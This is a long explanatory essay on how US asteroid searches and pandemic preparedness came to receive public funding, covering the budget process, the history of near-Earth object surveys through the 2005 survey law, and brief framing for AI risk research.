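# How planetary defense and pandemic preparedness won public funding, and what that teaches about AI risk research

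## How governments come to pay for protection against rare disasters

Planetary defense means finding and tracking asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to Earth's orbit, and preparing to deflect one or limit its damage. Pandemic preparedness is the work that governments and scientists do before an outbreak to detect, prevent or limit it. Both fields began with a few advocates and very little money, and both later received large sums from the US government. Asteroid searching gained a legal mandate and then a named place in NASA's budget, while pandemic funding rose with each outbreak and fell afterward. Research on catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence is at an earlier stage. Private donors provided much of its first funding, and governments have only begun to contribute. All three fields need money every year to protect against events that don't happen in most years.

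### What the money buys

Astronomers search for asteroids that come close to Earth, called near-Earth objects, by photographing the same patch of sky several times in a night. Software picks out the points of light that have moved against the stars. Astronomers then track each new object until they can calculate its orbit and, from that, its chance of hitting Earth in the coming decades. They measure progress by survey completeness, the share of the estimated population above a given size that they have found. A smaller branch of the field designs and tests spacecraft that could push an object off course years before an impact.

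*Financing the Pandemic Cycle* (Fan, Kim and colleagues, 2024) divides the work done before an outbreak into prevention and preparedness. Prevention means keeping a pathogen from passing from animals or a laboratory into people, and preparedness means building the capacity to respond once it has. In everyday usage, "preparedness" covers both. The research is mainly on vaccines, drugs and tests, which US officials call medical countermeasures when they are meant to defend against an outbreak or a biological attack.

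AI risk research looks for ways to prevent catastrophic harm from AI systems. Some researchers work on alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the aims its developers intend. Evaluation researchers test what a system can do, such as whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Others build monitoring tools to catch dangerous behavior while a system is in use. A safety test of an AI model may be out of date when the next model appears, whereas knowledge of an asteroid's orbit stays useful for decades.

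### Why markets underpay

A public good benefits everyone, nobody can exclude others from it, and one person's use leaves no less for the next. Fan and colleagues give the example of workers who harvest bat guano in a Liberian cave. If protective equipment keeps them from catching a new virus, people in Uruguay, Japan and Egypt are safer too, and the benefit to one country doesn't reduce the benefit to the others. None of those people has a reason to pay for the equipment so long as somebody else might. Economists call this free riding, and if everyone does it, nobody buys the equipment.

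A catalog of asteroid orbits fits the definition of a public good almost perfectly, since anyone can use a published orbit, whether or not they helped pay for the telescope. Pandemic preparedness and AI safety fit less closely because some protection can be sold. A company can sell a vaccine, and an AI developer can charge more for a model that behaves reliably. But a vaccine against a disease that has not yet appeared has no customers, and a developer that spends heavily on averting a catastrophe bears the full cost while most of the benefit goes to others. The theory of public goods therefore predicts some private funding in these two fields, but too little.

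The usual remedy is for a government to tax everyone and buy the good. This works tolerably well for national defense. But when a good benefits the whole world, governments can free ride on one another just as individuals do. Fan and colleagues conclude that a country will underinvest in preparedness when most of the benefit goes to other countries.

### Budgeting for something that probably will not happen

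An invented case shows the arithmetic. Suppose a disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any year and would cost $2 trillion. The expected yearly loss is the probability times the cost:

0.001 × $2,000 billion = $2 billion a year

A program costing $300 million a year that reduced the damage by a quarter would save $500 million a year on average, so it would be worth funding. Yet the chance of no disaster during a four-year presidential term is 0.999⁴, or about 99.6 percent. A president who funds the program will almost certainly leave office before it prevents any damage, and canceling it would almost certainly do no visible harm in that time. Fan and colleagues make the same point about political cycles: leaders favor gains that voters can see while they are still in office. They put the economic damage from COVID-19 in the trillions of dollars and investment in preparedness at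 around $10 billion a year.

The result also depends heavily on the estimated probability. If the true probability is 1 in 10,000, the program saves only $50 million a year and is not worth its cost. Waiting will not settle which estimate is right, because thirty years without a disaster are very likely under both (97 percent for the higher probability, 99.7 percent for the lower). Asteroid researchers can count craters and known objects, and pandemic researchers have a historical record, though it is short for the worst outbreaks. An AI catastrophe has no past frequency to count, so estimates rest on argument and judgment. The formula also helps little when the loss might include human extinction, which has no agreed price.

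### From authorization to spending

In the United States, a program that overcomes these obstacles must still go through the federal budget process, which follows a fiscal year from October 1 to September 30. The usual order is authorization, budget request, appropriation, and spending.

An authorization is a law that sets up an agency, program or goal. It may name a spending level, but the money comes from a separate law, an appropriation. House and Senate rules, not the Constitution, require the authorization to come first, and Congress can set those rules aside (Saturno, *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*, 2023). It often does. The Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026) lists 1,447 authorizations of spending that had lapsed before fiscal 2026 began. Congress provided $494 billion that year for activities under 512 of them.

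The budget request is the President's yearly proposal for each agency, due on the first Monday in February. Agencies follow it with detailed justifications. The request is the starting point for debate, and Congress is free to ignore it.

An appropriation is the law that provides the money. The House and Senate appropriations committees each have 12 subcommittees, and each subcommittee writes one bill a year. *The Appropriations Process* (Saturno and Lynch, 2023) explains that these bills mostly give lump sums to broad accounts. The committees divide the money further in written reports, which generally lack the force of law but which agencies tend to follow. A budget line is a named entry in an agency's regular budget with its own sum. For a small program, that entry often appears in a committee report or the agency's own budget justification rather than in the law.

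NASA's fiscal 2024 budget, as reported in the Congressional Research Service's *NASA Appropriations and Authorizations* (2024), shows how much a sum can change during the budget process.

| Stage, fiscal 2024 | NASA total ($ millions) | Planetary science ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized level | none | none |
| President's request | 27,185 | 3,383 |
| House bill as introduced | 25,367 | 3,100 |
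| Senate committee bill | 25,000 | 2,683 |
| Enacted appropriation | 24,875 | 2,717 |

The planetary science budget came out about a fifth smaller than the President had requested. Planetary defense is part of that budget, so its managers had to defend their share of a smaller total.

In only four years from fiscal 1977 to fiscal 2023 did Congress enact all its regular spending bills before the October 1 deadline, most recently for fiscal 1997. When it misses the deadline, it passes a continuing resolution, which normally continues funding at the previous year's rate and forbids agencies to start new programs. A new research program can therefore have support in both chambers and still wait months for funding. Congress missed the deadline again for fiscal 2027. It passed a continuing resolution lasting until December 11, 2026 (Smith 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*), and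 the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the last five of its bills on November 16.

The last stage is spending, which begins when an agency commits the money through contracts, grants or salaries. By law, an agency generally must spend the full amount Congress appropriated, and no more, on the purposes Congress chose. The rule against spending less is now in dispute. The President may propose canceling funds and withhold them for 45 days while Congress considers the proposal. In 2025 President Trump proposed canceling $4.9 billion in foreign aid so late in the fiscal year that the money would expire before the 45 days ended. Budget lawyers call this a pocket rescission. Trump did it again in September 2026 with more than $800 million across 11 domestic accounts, as Freking (2026) reported in *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending*. The Government Accountability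 Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, considers pocket rescissions illegal. The White House budget office interprets the same law as permitting them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act*. The Supreme Court declined to block the 2025 cancellation, but it cited the President's authority over foreign affairs, so whether he can cancel domestic funds this way remains unsettled.

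### Emergency money and money that lasts

Most appropriations expire after one year. Congress can also provide multiyear money, which an agency may commit over a longer set period, or "no-year" money, which stays available until the agency has used it. Longer-lived money suits long projects such as building a telescope or running a vaccine trial, and it is less exposed to a pocket rescission, which depends on the money being close to expiring. It also makes funding histories harder to interpret, because a program can keep spending an old appropriation for years after Congress has stopped adding to it.

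An emergency supplemental is an appropriation that Congress passes outside the regular budget in response to a crisis. In the regular budget, each subcommittee receives a share of a capped total, so an extra dollar for asteroid searching has to come from something else in the same bill. Congress can keep emergency spending from counting against the limits by labeling it an emergency requirement in the text of a bill (Aherne 2023, *Budget Enforcement Rules*). For fiscal 2021, the White House budget office raised the legal caps by about $193 billion to make room for spending with that label.

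The rules therefore make it easier to pay for a response than for preparation. A senator who wants $500 million for vaccine research in a quiet year must find $500 million in cuts or secure a higher spending total, but doesn't have to do either during an outbreak. Waiting until then is harmful because an epidemic that grows exponentially becomes harder to contain every week. *Public Health Preparedness* (GAO, 2023) reports that, according to officials at the Department of Health and Human Services, preparing a request for supplemental funding and getting it approved inside the administration can take two to three months before Congress receives it.

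### Programs that exist in law and receive nothing

Congress authorizes programs and appropriates money for them in separate acts, so it can create a program and never pay for it. Saturno notes that this is true even when the authorizing law calls for "not less than" a certain amount. If Congress simply provides too little, the agency still has its legal duty, under a principle that dates to an 1886 Supreme Court decision, but it may not use money meant for something else to fulfill it. This leaves the agency with an unfunded mandate, as happened to NASA after a 2005 law set a more demanding asteroid survey goal.

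The Public Health Emergency Fund is an extreme case because it has existed in law for forty years but was practically empty for most of that time. Congress created it in 1983 so that health officials could act quickly in any kind of health emergency. According to GAO, it received money in 1987 and 1993, both times through supplemental appropriations, and officials last drew on it in 1993, for a hantavirus outbreak. By June 2023 it held about $57,000. A bill in the 2019–2021 Congress would have added $5 billion, but it did not become law.

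### Three tests of sustained funding

So a large appropriation in a single year is weak evidence that a government has committed to working on a problem permanently. Three tests provide better evidence.

**The program should have its own line in the regular yearly budget.** That line should state a specific sum, separate from any supplemental funding. Outsiders can then compare one year with the next, and anyone who wants to cut the program has to do so openly. A program funded from a larger account can shrink without anyone outside the agency noticing. Because programs are sometimes renamed, anyone applying this test should track the work as well as the name.

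**Survival through a change of government.** A program's funding may depend on one president or one committee chair. The first budget a new administration proposes and the first appropriation Congress passes under it are evidence of whether support is broader than that. If a new president proposes to end a program and Congress funds it anyway, the program passes this test more convincingly than if nobody had challenged it.

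Sudden, visible events draw political attention to a danger, and money often follows. The increase has lasted if funding does not fall back to its old level once the event has passed. Testing this means comparing regular appropriations some years before the event with those some years after, adjusted for inflation. Supplemental appropriations should be counted separately, because otherwise a one-time surge will look like growth.

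The tests can give different results for the same program. In 2018 Congress created a second health reserve, the Infectious Diseases Rapid Response Reserve Fund, for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The fund received a regular appropriation every year from 2019 to 2023, including after the change of president in 2021. By GAO's figures, it received $800 million in total over those five years and still held $560.5 million in May 2023, far more than before the pandemic. But $600 million of the total came from two emergency laws in 2020. The regular appropriation was $50 million in 2019 and $85 million in 2020, then fell to $10 million, $20 million and $35 million in the next three years.

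## 1973 to 1998: asteroid searches before NASA had a survey goal

The first dedicated search for near-Earth asteroids began in 1973, when Eleanor Helin and Eugene Shoemaker started photographing the sky with a small, 46-centimeter telescope at Palomar Observatory in California. They had a NASA contract and relied on student labor. In *The Palomar planet-crossing asteroid survey, 1973–1978* (1979), Helin and Shoemaker thank the Hale Observatories for their support and name fourteen Caltech students without whom they could not have done the observing.

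In 1972, astronomers knew of only 13 asteroids that crossed Earth's orbit, according to NASA's *The Near-Earth Objects Survey Workgroup Report* (1995), and had found most of them while photographing the sky for other reasons. The Palomar search found 12 planet-crossing asteroids in its first five years. From this small sample, Helin and Shoemaker estimated that there were 700 Apollos, give or take 300, which are asteroids that cross Earth's orbit and take more than a year to circle the Sun. Shoemaker and his wife, Carolyn, began a second search with the same telescope in the early 1980s. By 1995, Helin's program had found 65 near-Earth asteroids, about a fifth of those then known, according to Caltech's *The Helin Commemorative Exhibit*.

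### How a survey finds asteroids and estimates how many it has missed

The Palomar observers looked for moving objects by eye, comparing two films of the same area of sky in a stereo microscope. In the electronic surveys that followed, software compared three scans taken about an hour apart. The third scan helped rule out false detections.

Three scans give an object's position and speed, but most moving objects are harmless members of the main asteroid belt between Mars and Jupiter. Observers therefore followed up only those moving at an unusual rate. They needed sightings on at least two more nights, preferably spread over a week, to calculate a rough orbit. That was usually enough to show whether the object could threaten Earth within a century. Finding an object again years later takes a longer series of observations, but half of the objects a survey discovers fade from view within about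 18 days.

To know how much work remained, astronomers also had to estimate how many near-Earth objects there were. They used craters on the Moon, which show how often objects of each size have struck it, and the discoveries so far, corrected for the kinds of object that telescopes tend to miss. The early catalogs contained too few dark asteroids, for example, because a dark asteroid has to be about twice as wide as a pale one to look equally bright. The 1995 NASA report estimated that there were about 2,000 near-Earth objects wider than 1 kilometer, of which astronomers had found about 7 percent, or roughly 140. But it also gave a range of 1,000 to 2,000, and if the true number had been 1,000, the same discoveries would have been 14 percent of the total.

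Alan Harris of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory tested survey designs by simulation. Harris generated 1,000 imaginary orbits, calculated each object's position and brightness at every new moon for ten years, and counted how many a given telescope would have detected. The best strategy was to cover all of the accessible sky every month, even though this required shorter exposures that missed fainter objects. Harris also found that about 7 percent of the objects would move like main-belt asteroids every time a telescope saw them, so a ten-year search that followed up only unusual movers could not recognize more than 92 percent of the population. To do better, a survey would have to scan the sky often enough to calculate an orbit for everything that moved.

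### Spacewatch and its donors

Tom Gehrels and Robert McMillan founded Spacewatch at the University of Arizona in 1980. According to *The History of Spacewatch* (Brucker, Larsen and colleagues, 2019), they set out to study the populations of asteroids and comets across the solar system, and protecting Earth became a goal later. They replaced film with light-sensitive electronic chips called charge-coupled devices (CCDs).

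The university provided Spacewatch with a 0.9-meter telescope and NASA paid for the first instrument work, according to *History and Current Programs*, a chapter of NASA's 1992 study of asteroid searches. Spacewatch's *Funding* credits a personal gift from Bernard Oliver, a vice president of Hewlett-Packard, with having "saved" the project in the early 1980s. The detector Spacewatch was using by 1983 was too small to find near-Earth asteroids, and the software took about five years to write. Spacewatch did not find its first near-Earth asteroid with a CCD until October 1989. By 1992 it was finding about as many near-Earth objects as the photographic searches.

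A second telescope, 1.8 meters across, opened in 1997. TerraDaily reports that it cost $5 million and lists foundations, companies, individual donors, NASA and the Air Force's research office among the contributors. *Alt-Az Spacewatch Telescope*, a report on the NASA grant, puts NASA's share at about a third of the construction cost. Private sources paid for all of the dome and building. The Planetary Society, a membership organization that promotes space exploration, gave grants in 1997 to amateur astronomers who tracked asteroids.

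Private money thus rescued one of the main searches and later paid for much of its equipment. Donors were adding to government funding, since NASA had helped to fund both Palomar and Spacewatch from the start, but the amounts were very small. In 1992 the worldwide effort came to fewer than a dozen full-time workers, and in 1995 NASA was spending about $1 million a year on searches.

### From the dinosaurs to a risk estimate

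In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez and their colleagues proposed that an asteroid about 6 miles wide had struck Earth 65 million years ago and caused the mass extinction that ended the age of the dinosaurs. Their evidence was a layer in rocks at Gubbio, Italy, that was rich in iridium, a metal rare in Earth's crust and more common in asteroids.

Clark Chapman, a planetary scientist who took part in the early meetings, found no evidence that this discovery led NASA to take an interest in the danger. His *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (1998) traced NASA's interest to a June 1980 retreat of the agency's outside advisers on Martha's Vineyard. One group there, which included Oliver, proposed that NASA study the hazard from asteroids and comets. The following summer, NASA held a workshop on the subject at Snowmass, Colorado, chaired by Shoemaker. The Alvarez paper had appeared by then,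 and a member of the Alvarez team attended.

At Snowmass a small group that included Chapman began to compare the danger with other natural hazards. Chapman and David Morrison of NASA developed the comparison further and published it in *Nature* in 1994. They calculated an expected yearly loss, counted in deaths instead of dollars. Chapman's history puts the interval between impacts that could threaten civilization at a few hundred thousand years, and Chapman told Congress that a mile-wide asteroid would kill hundreds of millions to billions of people. Suppose, then, that such an impact happens once in 300,000 years and kills 1 billion people out of 6 billion:

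1 billion deaths ÷ 300,000 years ≈ 3,300 deaths a year on average

(70 ÷ 300,000) × (1 ÷ 6) ≈ a 1 in 26,000 chance of dying this way during a 70-year life

This is close to the figure that Chapman showed a House subcommittee in May 1998. His chart put an American's chance of dying from an impact at about 1 in 20,000, the same as the chance of dying in an airplane crash, according to *Asteroids*, a NASA memorandum on the hearing (Cherry, 1998).

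The comparison with airplane crashes was memorable and gave members of Congress a reason to take the subject seriously, but the number is uncertain. Applied to the whole world, 1 in 20,000 implies around 4,000 deaths a year. In his own history, written the same year, Chapman put the figure in the hundreds. The risks are also comparable only on average, because airplane crashes kill people every year and asteroids almost never do. Chapman, who had received no money to study the subject, thought a better search was worth its cost but that many other hazards deserved more urgent attention.

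### Congress asks for a plan and doesn't fund it

In 1989 an asteroid now called Asclepius passed close to Earth, and astronomers discovered it only after its closest approach. *Planetary Defense* (1997), an article in the Air Force's *Airpower Journal*, uses the episode to show how little anyone was doing about such objects. It notes that the only people looking for them were astronomers on "shoestring" academic budgets.

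The following year the House science committee told NASA to carry out two studies, one on how to find Earth-crossing asteroids much faster and another on how to deflect or destroy one. The committee thought an impact extremely unlikely but called it "only prudent to assess the nature of the threat." Morrison (1999), in *Death of US Congressman George E. Brown*, reproduces the request and dates it to 1991, while the 1995 NASA report places it in the NASA authorization of 1990. The text he reproduces mentions no particular asteroid, so the main evidence linking the request to Asclepius is the timing.

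Morrison edited the resulting detection study, NASA's *The Spaceguard Survey* (1992). It was named after a fictional asteroid survey in Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Rendezvous with Rama*. The study proposed building six 2.5-meter telescopes around the world at $8 million each, plus a center to coordinate the observations, for a total of $50 million. The network would find about 91 percent of the potentially hazardous asteroids wider than 1 kilometer within 25 years.

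The study's estimates of running costs were less consistent. It gives $8 million to $10 million a year in one place and $10 million to $15 million in another. Its separate items add up to $13 million to $16 million: six sites at $1.5 million to $2 million each, plus $2 million for the center and $2 million for follow-up observing. Other countries were to pay more than half of the total. NASA's proposed share rose from $3 million in fiscal 1993 to $8 million in 1997 and 1998.

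George Brown, a California Democrat with a physics degree, held a hearing on the findings in March 1993. He conceded that no asteroid had ever killed any member's constituents, but argued that Congress should oversee anything that bore on public welfare, particularly where its attention might prompt an administration to act. The administration did not act, and nobody built the six-telescope network. Morrison (2002) recalled in *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids* that the idea had very little support outside the House committee. Some of the resistance came from within NASA, where, Chapman reports, a former head of the space science division had deliberately played the subject down.

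### A comet hits Jupiter and the plan gets cheaper

In July 1994 the fragments of Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 struck Jupiter, releasing energy equivalent to millions of megatons of TNT. Astronomers around the world watched the fireballs and the dark clouds they left behind. Before then, people had known about impacts only from old craters and calculations.

The same month, the House committee approved an amendment under which NASA would work with the Defense Department and foreign space agencies to catalog all Earth-crossing comets and asteroids wider than 1 kilometer within ten years, "to the extent practicable." The committee also asked NASA for a plan, and NASA assigned it to a group chaired by Shoemaker, which reported in June 1995.

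Shoemaker's group calculated that, at the current rate of spending, astronomers would find about 25 percent of the large objects in ten years and would not reach 90 percent until the middle of the twenty-first century. The group proposed a program costing $24 million over five years and $3.5 million a year after that. This was far cheaper than the 1992 network, mainly because detectors had improved. Air Force research had produced large CCDs that captured most of the light reaching them, so a survey could use fewer and smaller telescopes, including some existing ones.

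| | 1992 proposal | 1995 proposal | NASA's program in 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telescopes | Six new ones of 2.5 m | Two of about 2 m, plus one or two smaller existing ones | Upgrades to existing telescopes |
| Cost | $50 million to build; $8–15 million a year to run, shared among countries | $24 million over five years, then $3.5 million a year, for NASA's part | $3 million a year |
| Expected share of objects over 1 km | 91% in 25 years | 60–70% in 10 years, 90% in 15 | 90% in 10 years |

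Shoemaker's group thought that help from the Air Force and other countries might bring the 90 percent date forward to 2006. Without that help, its plan would miss the committee's ten-year deadline.

The comet is the clearest focusing event in this period. It quickly changed what Congress asked for but affected spending more slowly, and NASA's search budget had reached only $3 million a year by 1998. The Catalina Sky Survey, later one of the most productive searches, grew out of a part-time effort in 1996 by the astronomer Steve Larson and two undergraduates, who used film, a little-used telescope and a homemade device for comparing images.

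### The weapons laboratories

The committee's request for a study of deflection brought in people from military institutions, which knew the most about nuclear explosives and interceptors. In September 1994 scientists met at Chelyabinsk-70, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, to discuss protecting Earth from impacts, and planned another meeting for May 1995 at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California. The Air Force's chief of staff ordered an assessment of "defense of the planet" as a possible mission. Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos, where scientists designed the first atomic bombs, sat on Shoemaker's committee but withdrew from its recommendations about funding particular institutions.

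This worried some astronomers because the Cold War had just ended and asteroid defense gave weapons designers a new purpose. Any technology that can push an asteroid away from Earth could also, in principle, push one toward it. Chapman asked whether legitimate public concern would determine the response, or whether institutions that stood to gain from large scientific or military programs would distort it. The question applied to astronomers who wanted telescopes as well as to weapons laboratories. Chapman opposed building defenses in advance.

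The best argument for Chapman's position was the long warning that a survey would give. According to the 1992 NASA study, a survey could be expected to discover any large asteroid on a collision course several decades before it hit. Governments could then design a deflection mission for that object and would not need to keep weapons ready. The argument is weaker for long-period comets, because astronomers would have only months of warning. These comets take more than 20 years to go around the Sun and may be entering the inner solar system for the first time. The case for preparing a defense in advance is stronger if they make up more of the threat. The 1992 study attributed up to a quarter of the most energetic impacts to them. Canavan told the 1998 hearing that they might make up as much as half of the threat, and that nobody had a clear concept for dealing with them.

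The military contributed mainly to detection in these years. The Air Force had telescopes for tracking satellites, and Shoemaker's committee reported an estimate that one of them, with a new camera, could raise the worldwide discovery rate tenfold. Clementine II, a joint NASA and Defense Department asteroid mission, had lost its funding before the 1998 hearing. Canavan nevertheless praised the collaboration, and the subcommittee's chairman, Dana Rohrabacher, wanted to revive the mission.

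### What kind of goal NASA adopted in 1998

On March 11, 1998, astronomers announced that a mile-wide asteroid, 1997 XF11, had a small chance of hitting Earth in 2028. The prediction made headlines worldwide, and a correction followed the next day. Two Hollywood films about impacts came out that summer. Chapman thought the films were starting to make people take the hazard more seriously, although the false alarm had damaged astronomers' credibility.

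Rohrabacher's subcommittee held its hearing on May 21, after the false alarm and before the summer's second film. Rohrabacher complained that NASA could find $50 million to broadcast pictures of Earth, as the vice president wanted, but not a few million to follow Shoemaker's plan. Carl Pilcher, a NASA official, replied that the agency was committed to cataloging 90 percent of near-Earth objects wider than 1 kilometer within a decade. It had doubled the search budget to $3 million a year and would spend at least that much in future. Pilcher said that NASA had adopted all of the Shoemaker committee's recommendations except the new 2-meter telescope, because upgrading existing telescopes would be enough.

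Without that telescope, the Shoemaker plan would have cost about $3.5 million a year over its first five years. NASA had therefore accepted a faster timetable than the committee's for slightly less money, and was relying on better detectors and the Air Force to make that possible. Canavan testified that the funding was a third to a half too low.

Later accounts disagree about the goal's legal status. In their history *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program*, Landis, Johnson and Fast of NASA write that Congress directed the agency to meet it. Records from the time suggest something weaker than a directive. The 1994 amendment came closest to an order, but Morrison identifies it as part of the House version of a bill, which binds an agency only if the Senate also passes it and the president signs it. The amendment also does not include the 90 percent figure. In 1998 Pilcher presented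 the target as NASA's own commitment and an objective in the agency's strategic plan. A 2005 report by the U.S. House of Representatives also calls it "NASA's current goal."

The 1998 goal is best understood as a promise NASA made after years of pressure from one House committee. NASA could have relaxed the goal without breaking a law, but it kept it and reached 90 percent at the end of 2010.

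## 1998 to 2010: two survey goals and four million dollars a year

NASA reached its 1998 goal two years late. Its search budget grew only from about $3 million a year at the start to $4.1 million a year from fiscal 2006. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Hearing Charter* (2007) breaks down the later figure: $3 million for search teams and telescopes, $500,000 for studies at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and $400,000 for the Minor Planet Center, which collects the world's asteroid observations and calculates orbits from them. The remainder went to other studies.

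House appropriators gave the search its own $1.6 million entry in the fiscal 1999 spending bill, according to the National Research Council's *Interim Report on Near-Earth Object Surveys and Hazard Mitigation Strategies* (2009). They left the entry out of later bills, but NASA had already awarded multiyear grants, so it had to take the money from other programs.

### Finding the large objects with borrowed telescopes

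NASA could keep its budget small because it built little of the equipment. The most productive search of the early years, LINEAR, used two 1-meter telescopes of a type designed for tracking satellites. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran it at the White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, and the Air Force and NASA shared the cost. LINEAR made more than half of all near-Earth asteroid discoveries from 1998 to 2004. A second search, NEAT, began on an Air Force telescope in Hawaii. The Catalina Sky Survey took the lead in 2005 with three telescopes in Arizona and Australia and a human observer who could spot faint moving objects that the software missed. NASA's $4 million a year understates the cost of the search, because the Air Force had already paid to develop much of the equipment.

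In October 2008 Catalina found an object a few meters wide that was about to hit Earth, the first time astronomers had discovered one before impact. Within six hours of the first observations, the Minor Planet Center had calculated when it would strike Sudan. It exploded harmlessly in the atmosphere 19 hours after its discovery.

Progress on the large objects slowed as fewer remained to be found. Astronomers knew of more than 600 objects wider than 1 kilometer by October 2002, 701 by December 2006 and over 800 by January 2010. In 2006 NASA estimated the total at 1,100, which meant that reaching 90 percent required finding 990. At about 30 discoveries a year, the surveys could not have found that many by the end of 2010, so reaching 90 percent that year also depended on a lower estimate of the population.

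### How a search lowers the estimated risk

Finding an asteroid does nothing to its orbit. But once astronomers have calculated the orbit and ruled out an impact in the next century, that object no longer contributes to the century's risk, and only the objects they haven't found still count:

remaining risk ≈ average risk × share not yet found

Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, reports before-and-after figures from *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord.

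| Size of asteroid | Average chance of an impact per century | Chance in the next century, given what surveys have found |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 km | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 120,000 |
| Over 10 km | 1 in 1.5 million | 1 in 150 million |

The first row matches the formula. When Ord wrote, astronomers had found more than 95 percent of the objects wider than 1 kilometer. If exactly 5 percent were missing, the remaining risk would be 1 in 100,000, and Ord's figure corresponds to about 4 percent missing. Astronomers have very probably found all of the largest asteroids, so the remaining risk from them mostly reflects doubt about the population estimate.

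Newberry assumes that an impact by an object of 1 to 10 kilometers would kill 1.9 billion people. On that assumption, the expected toll fell from 380,000 deaths per century to about 16,000. It fell because the search found no large asteroid on its way to Earth, which showed that most of the feared danger was absent this century. Nobody had to deflect an asteroid, so the drop does not represent lives saved. The search had value as protection because, before anyone had looked, there was a chance it would find an asteroid on course to hit Earth.

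Newberry estimates that value by supposing that a warning would give humanity a 1 in 20 chance of averting the deaths:

1/5,000 × 1/20 × 1.9 billion = 19,000 lives saved in expectation

Dividing $600 million, an estimate of all spending up to about 2019, by 19,000 gives roughly $31,600 per life. But much of that money was spent after 2010 on other work. The estimate of spending up to 2013 was only about $70 million, which would give about $3,700 per life, although it may leave out some costs. The 1 in 20 is a placeholder. If the true chance were 1 in 200, the cost per life would be ten times higher, but still far below the roughly $9 million that US agencies commonly assign to a life when judging whether a regulation is worthwhile.

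### The case for going down to 140 meters

The early success raised the question of whether to search for smaller objects. Edward Weiler, NASA's head of space science, told a House hearing in October 2002 that a full search for them would be premature. He added that if astronomers did it from the ground, NASA should have no part in it, because NASA was primarily a space mission agency. By then NASA had already asked a team of 12 scientists, chaired by Grant Stokes of Lincoln Laboratory, to study the idea.

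The result was NASA's *Study to Determine the Feasibility of Extending the Search for Near-Earth Objects* (2003). Stokes's team estimated how many objects there were of each size, how often they hit Earth and what damage they would do. It then simulated many possible search systems, allowing for weather and moonlight, and compared the cost of each with the risk it would remove.

The team estimated that after the 1-kilometer survey ended in 2008, impacts would still cause an average of about 300 casualties a year worldwide. Tsunamis from ocean impacts accounted for 53 percent of that, global climate effects for 30 percent and smaller impacts on land for 17 percent. A catalog containing 90 percent of the hazardous objects wider than 140 meters would reduce the average to below 30. The cheapest system would take 20 years and cost $236 million. The most expensive, which used a space telescope,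 would take seven years and cost $397 million.

Suppose that the finished catalog removes 270 casualties a year for just ten years:

$236 million ÷ 2,700 casualties ≈ $87,000 each

This assumes that governments would respond successfully to every warning, which the team did not claim. Its tsunami figure was also uncertain. For ocean impacts by objects smaller than 1 kilometer, the team used "casualties" as a proxy for property damage, and the National Research Council later doubted that anyone understood the tsunami hazard well enough to measure it. Without tsunamis, the total would fall to about 140 a year. The search would still look worthwhile, but by a smaller margin.

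Comets turned out to pose much less risk than Canavan had suggested to Congress in 1998. Stokes's team attributed only about 1 percent of the impact risk to them, which strengthened Chapman's case against building defenses in advance.

NASA called the findings preliminary. It wanted a much more detailed plan before deciding whether to go beyond the existing survey, according to an agency news release that Universe Today carried.

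### Apophis

Astronomers in Arizona discovered the asteroid 2004 MN4, now called Apophis, on June 19, 2004, and soon lost track of it. An Australian survey found it again on December 18. Automatic systems then calculated that it might hit Earth on April 13, 2029. *Astronomy* magazine reported in *2004 MN4* that the odds rose from 1 in 300 on December 23 to 1 in 60 the next day, and then to 1 in 37.

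The odds rose because astronomers were estimating the orbit more precisely. In simplified terms, suppose they know only that the asteroid will be somewhere along a line 300 Earth-widths long, and that Earth lies on the line. The chance of a collision is about 1 in 300. If new observations shorten the line to 37 Earth-widths and Earth still lies on it, the chance rises to about 1 in 37. Once the line no longer crosses Earth, the chance drops to zero.

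Older observations ruled out a 2029 impact by Apophis on December 27, the same day the odds peaked, according to Space.com's *Whew! Asteroid Won't Hit Earth in 2029, Scientists Now Say*. Apophis was the first asteroid to reach level 4 on the Torino scale, which rates impact threats from 0 to 10. An impact in 2036 remained possible, with odds put at 1 in 45,000 in 2007, until later observations ruled that out too.

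The Apophis scare probably helped the bill that became law, but the bill already existed. Representative Dana Rohrabacher, who had pressed NASA on asteroids in 1998, introduced the first version on June 9, 2004, ten days before the asteroid's discovery. It got no further than a subcommittee. Rohrabacher introduced the bill again on March 1, 2005, and this time opened the case for it with Apophis, warning that such an object could flatten an area the size of Texas. The science committee approved the bill by voice vote in May.

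### What Congress ordered in 2005

Congress included the George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act in a larger NASA authorization, which President Bush signed on December 30, 2005. The act is named for the congressman who had held the 1993 hearing on asteroids. It covers asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them closer to the Sun than 1.3 times Earth's average distance. NASA must "plan, develop, and implement" a program to find, track and catalog those at least 140 meters wide and determine their physical properties.

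The law required a survey, but finding 90 percent of the objects by the deadline was only a target. The US Code's *George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey* (2018) describes this as "the goal" of the program, to be reached within 15 years of enactment, or by the end of 2020. It was still firmer than the 1998 goal, which had begun as a promise by NASA.

The House Committee on Science's *George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act* (2005) shows what changed between Rohrabacher's bill and the law.

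| | House bill, May 2005 | Law, December 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest objects covered | 100 m | 140 m |
| 90 percent within 15 years | Stated in the committee's report | Stated in the law |
| Reports to Congress | Every year for five years, with a plan and budget request | One within a year, another in the fifth year |
| NASA's founding purposes | Adds asteroid and comet detection | Adds asteroid and comet detection |
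| Money authorized for the survey | $20 million for each of 2006 and 2007 | None |

Congress amended the National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958, the law that created NASA, to make detecting and tracking near-Earth objects part of the agency's work. This answered Weiler's objection, because NASA could no longer argue that searching from the ground was someone else's job.

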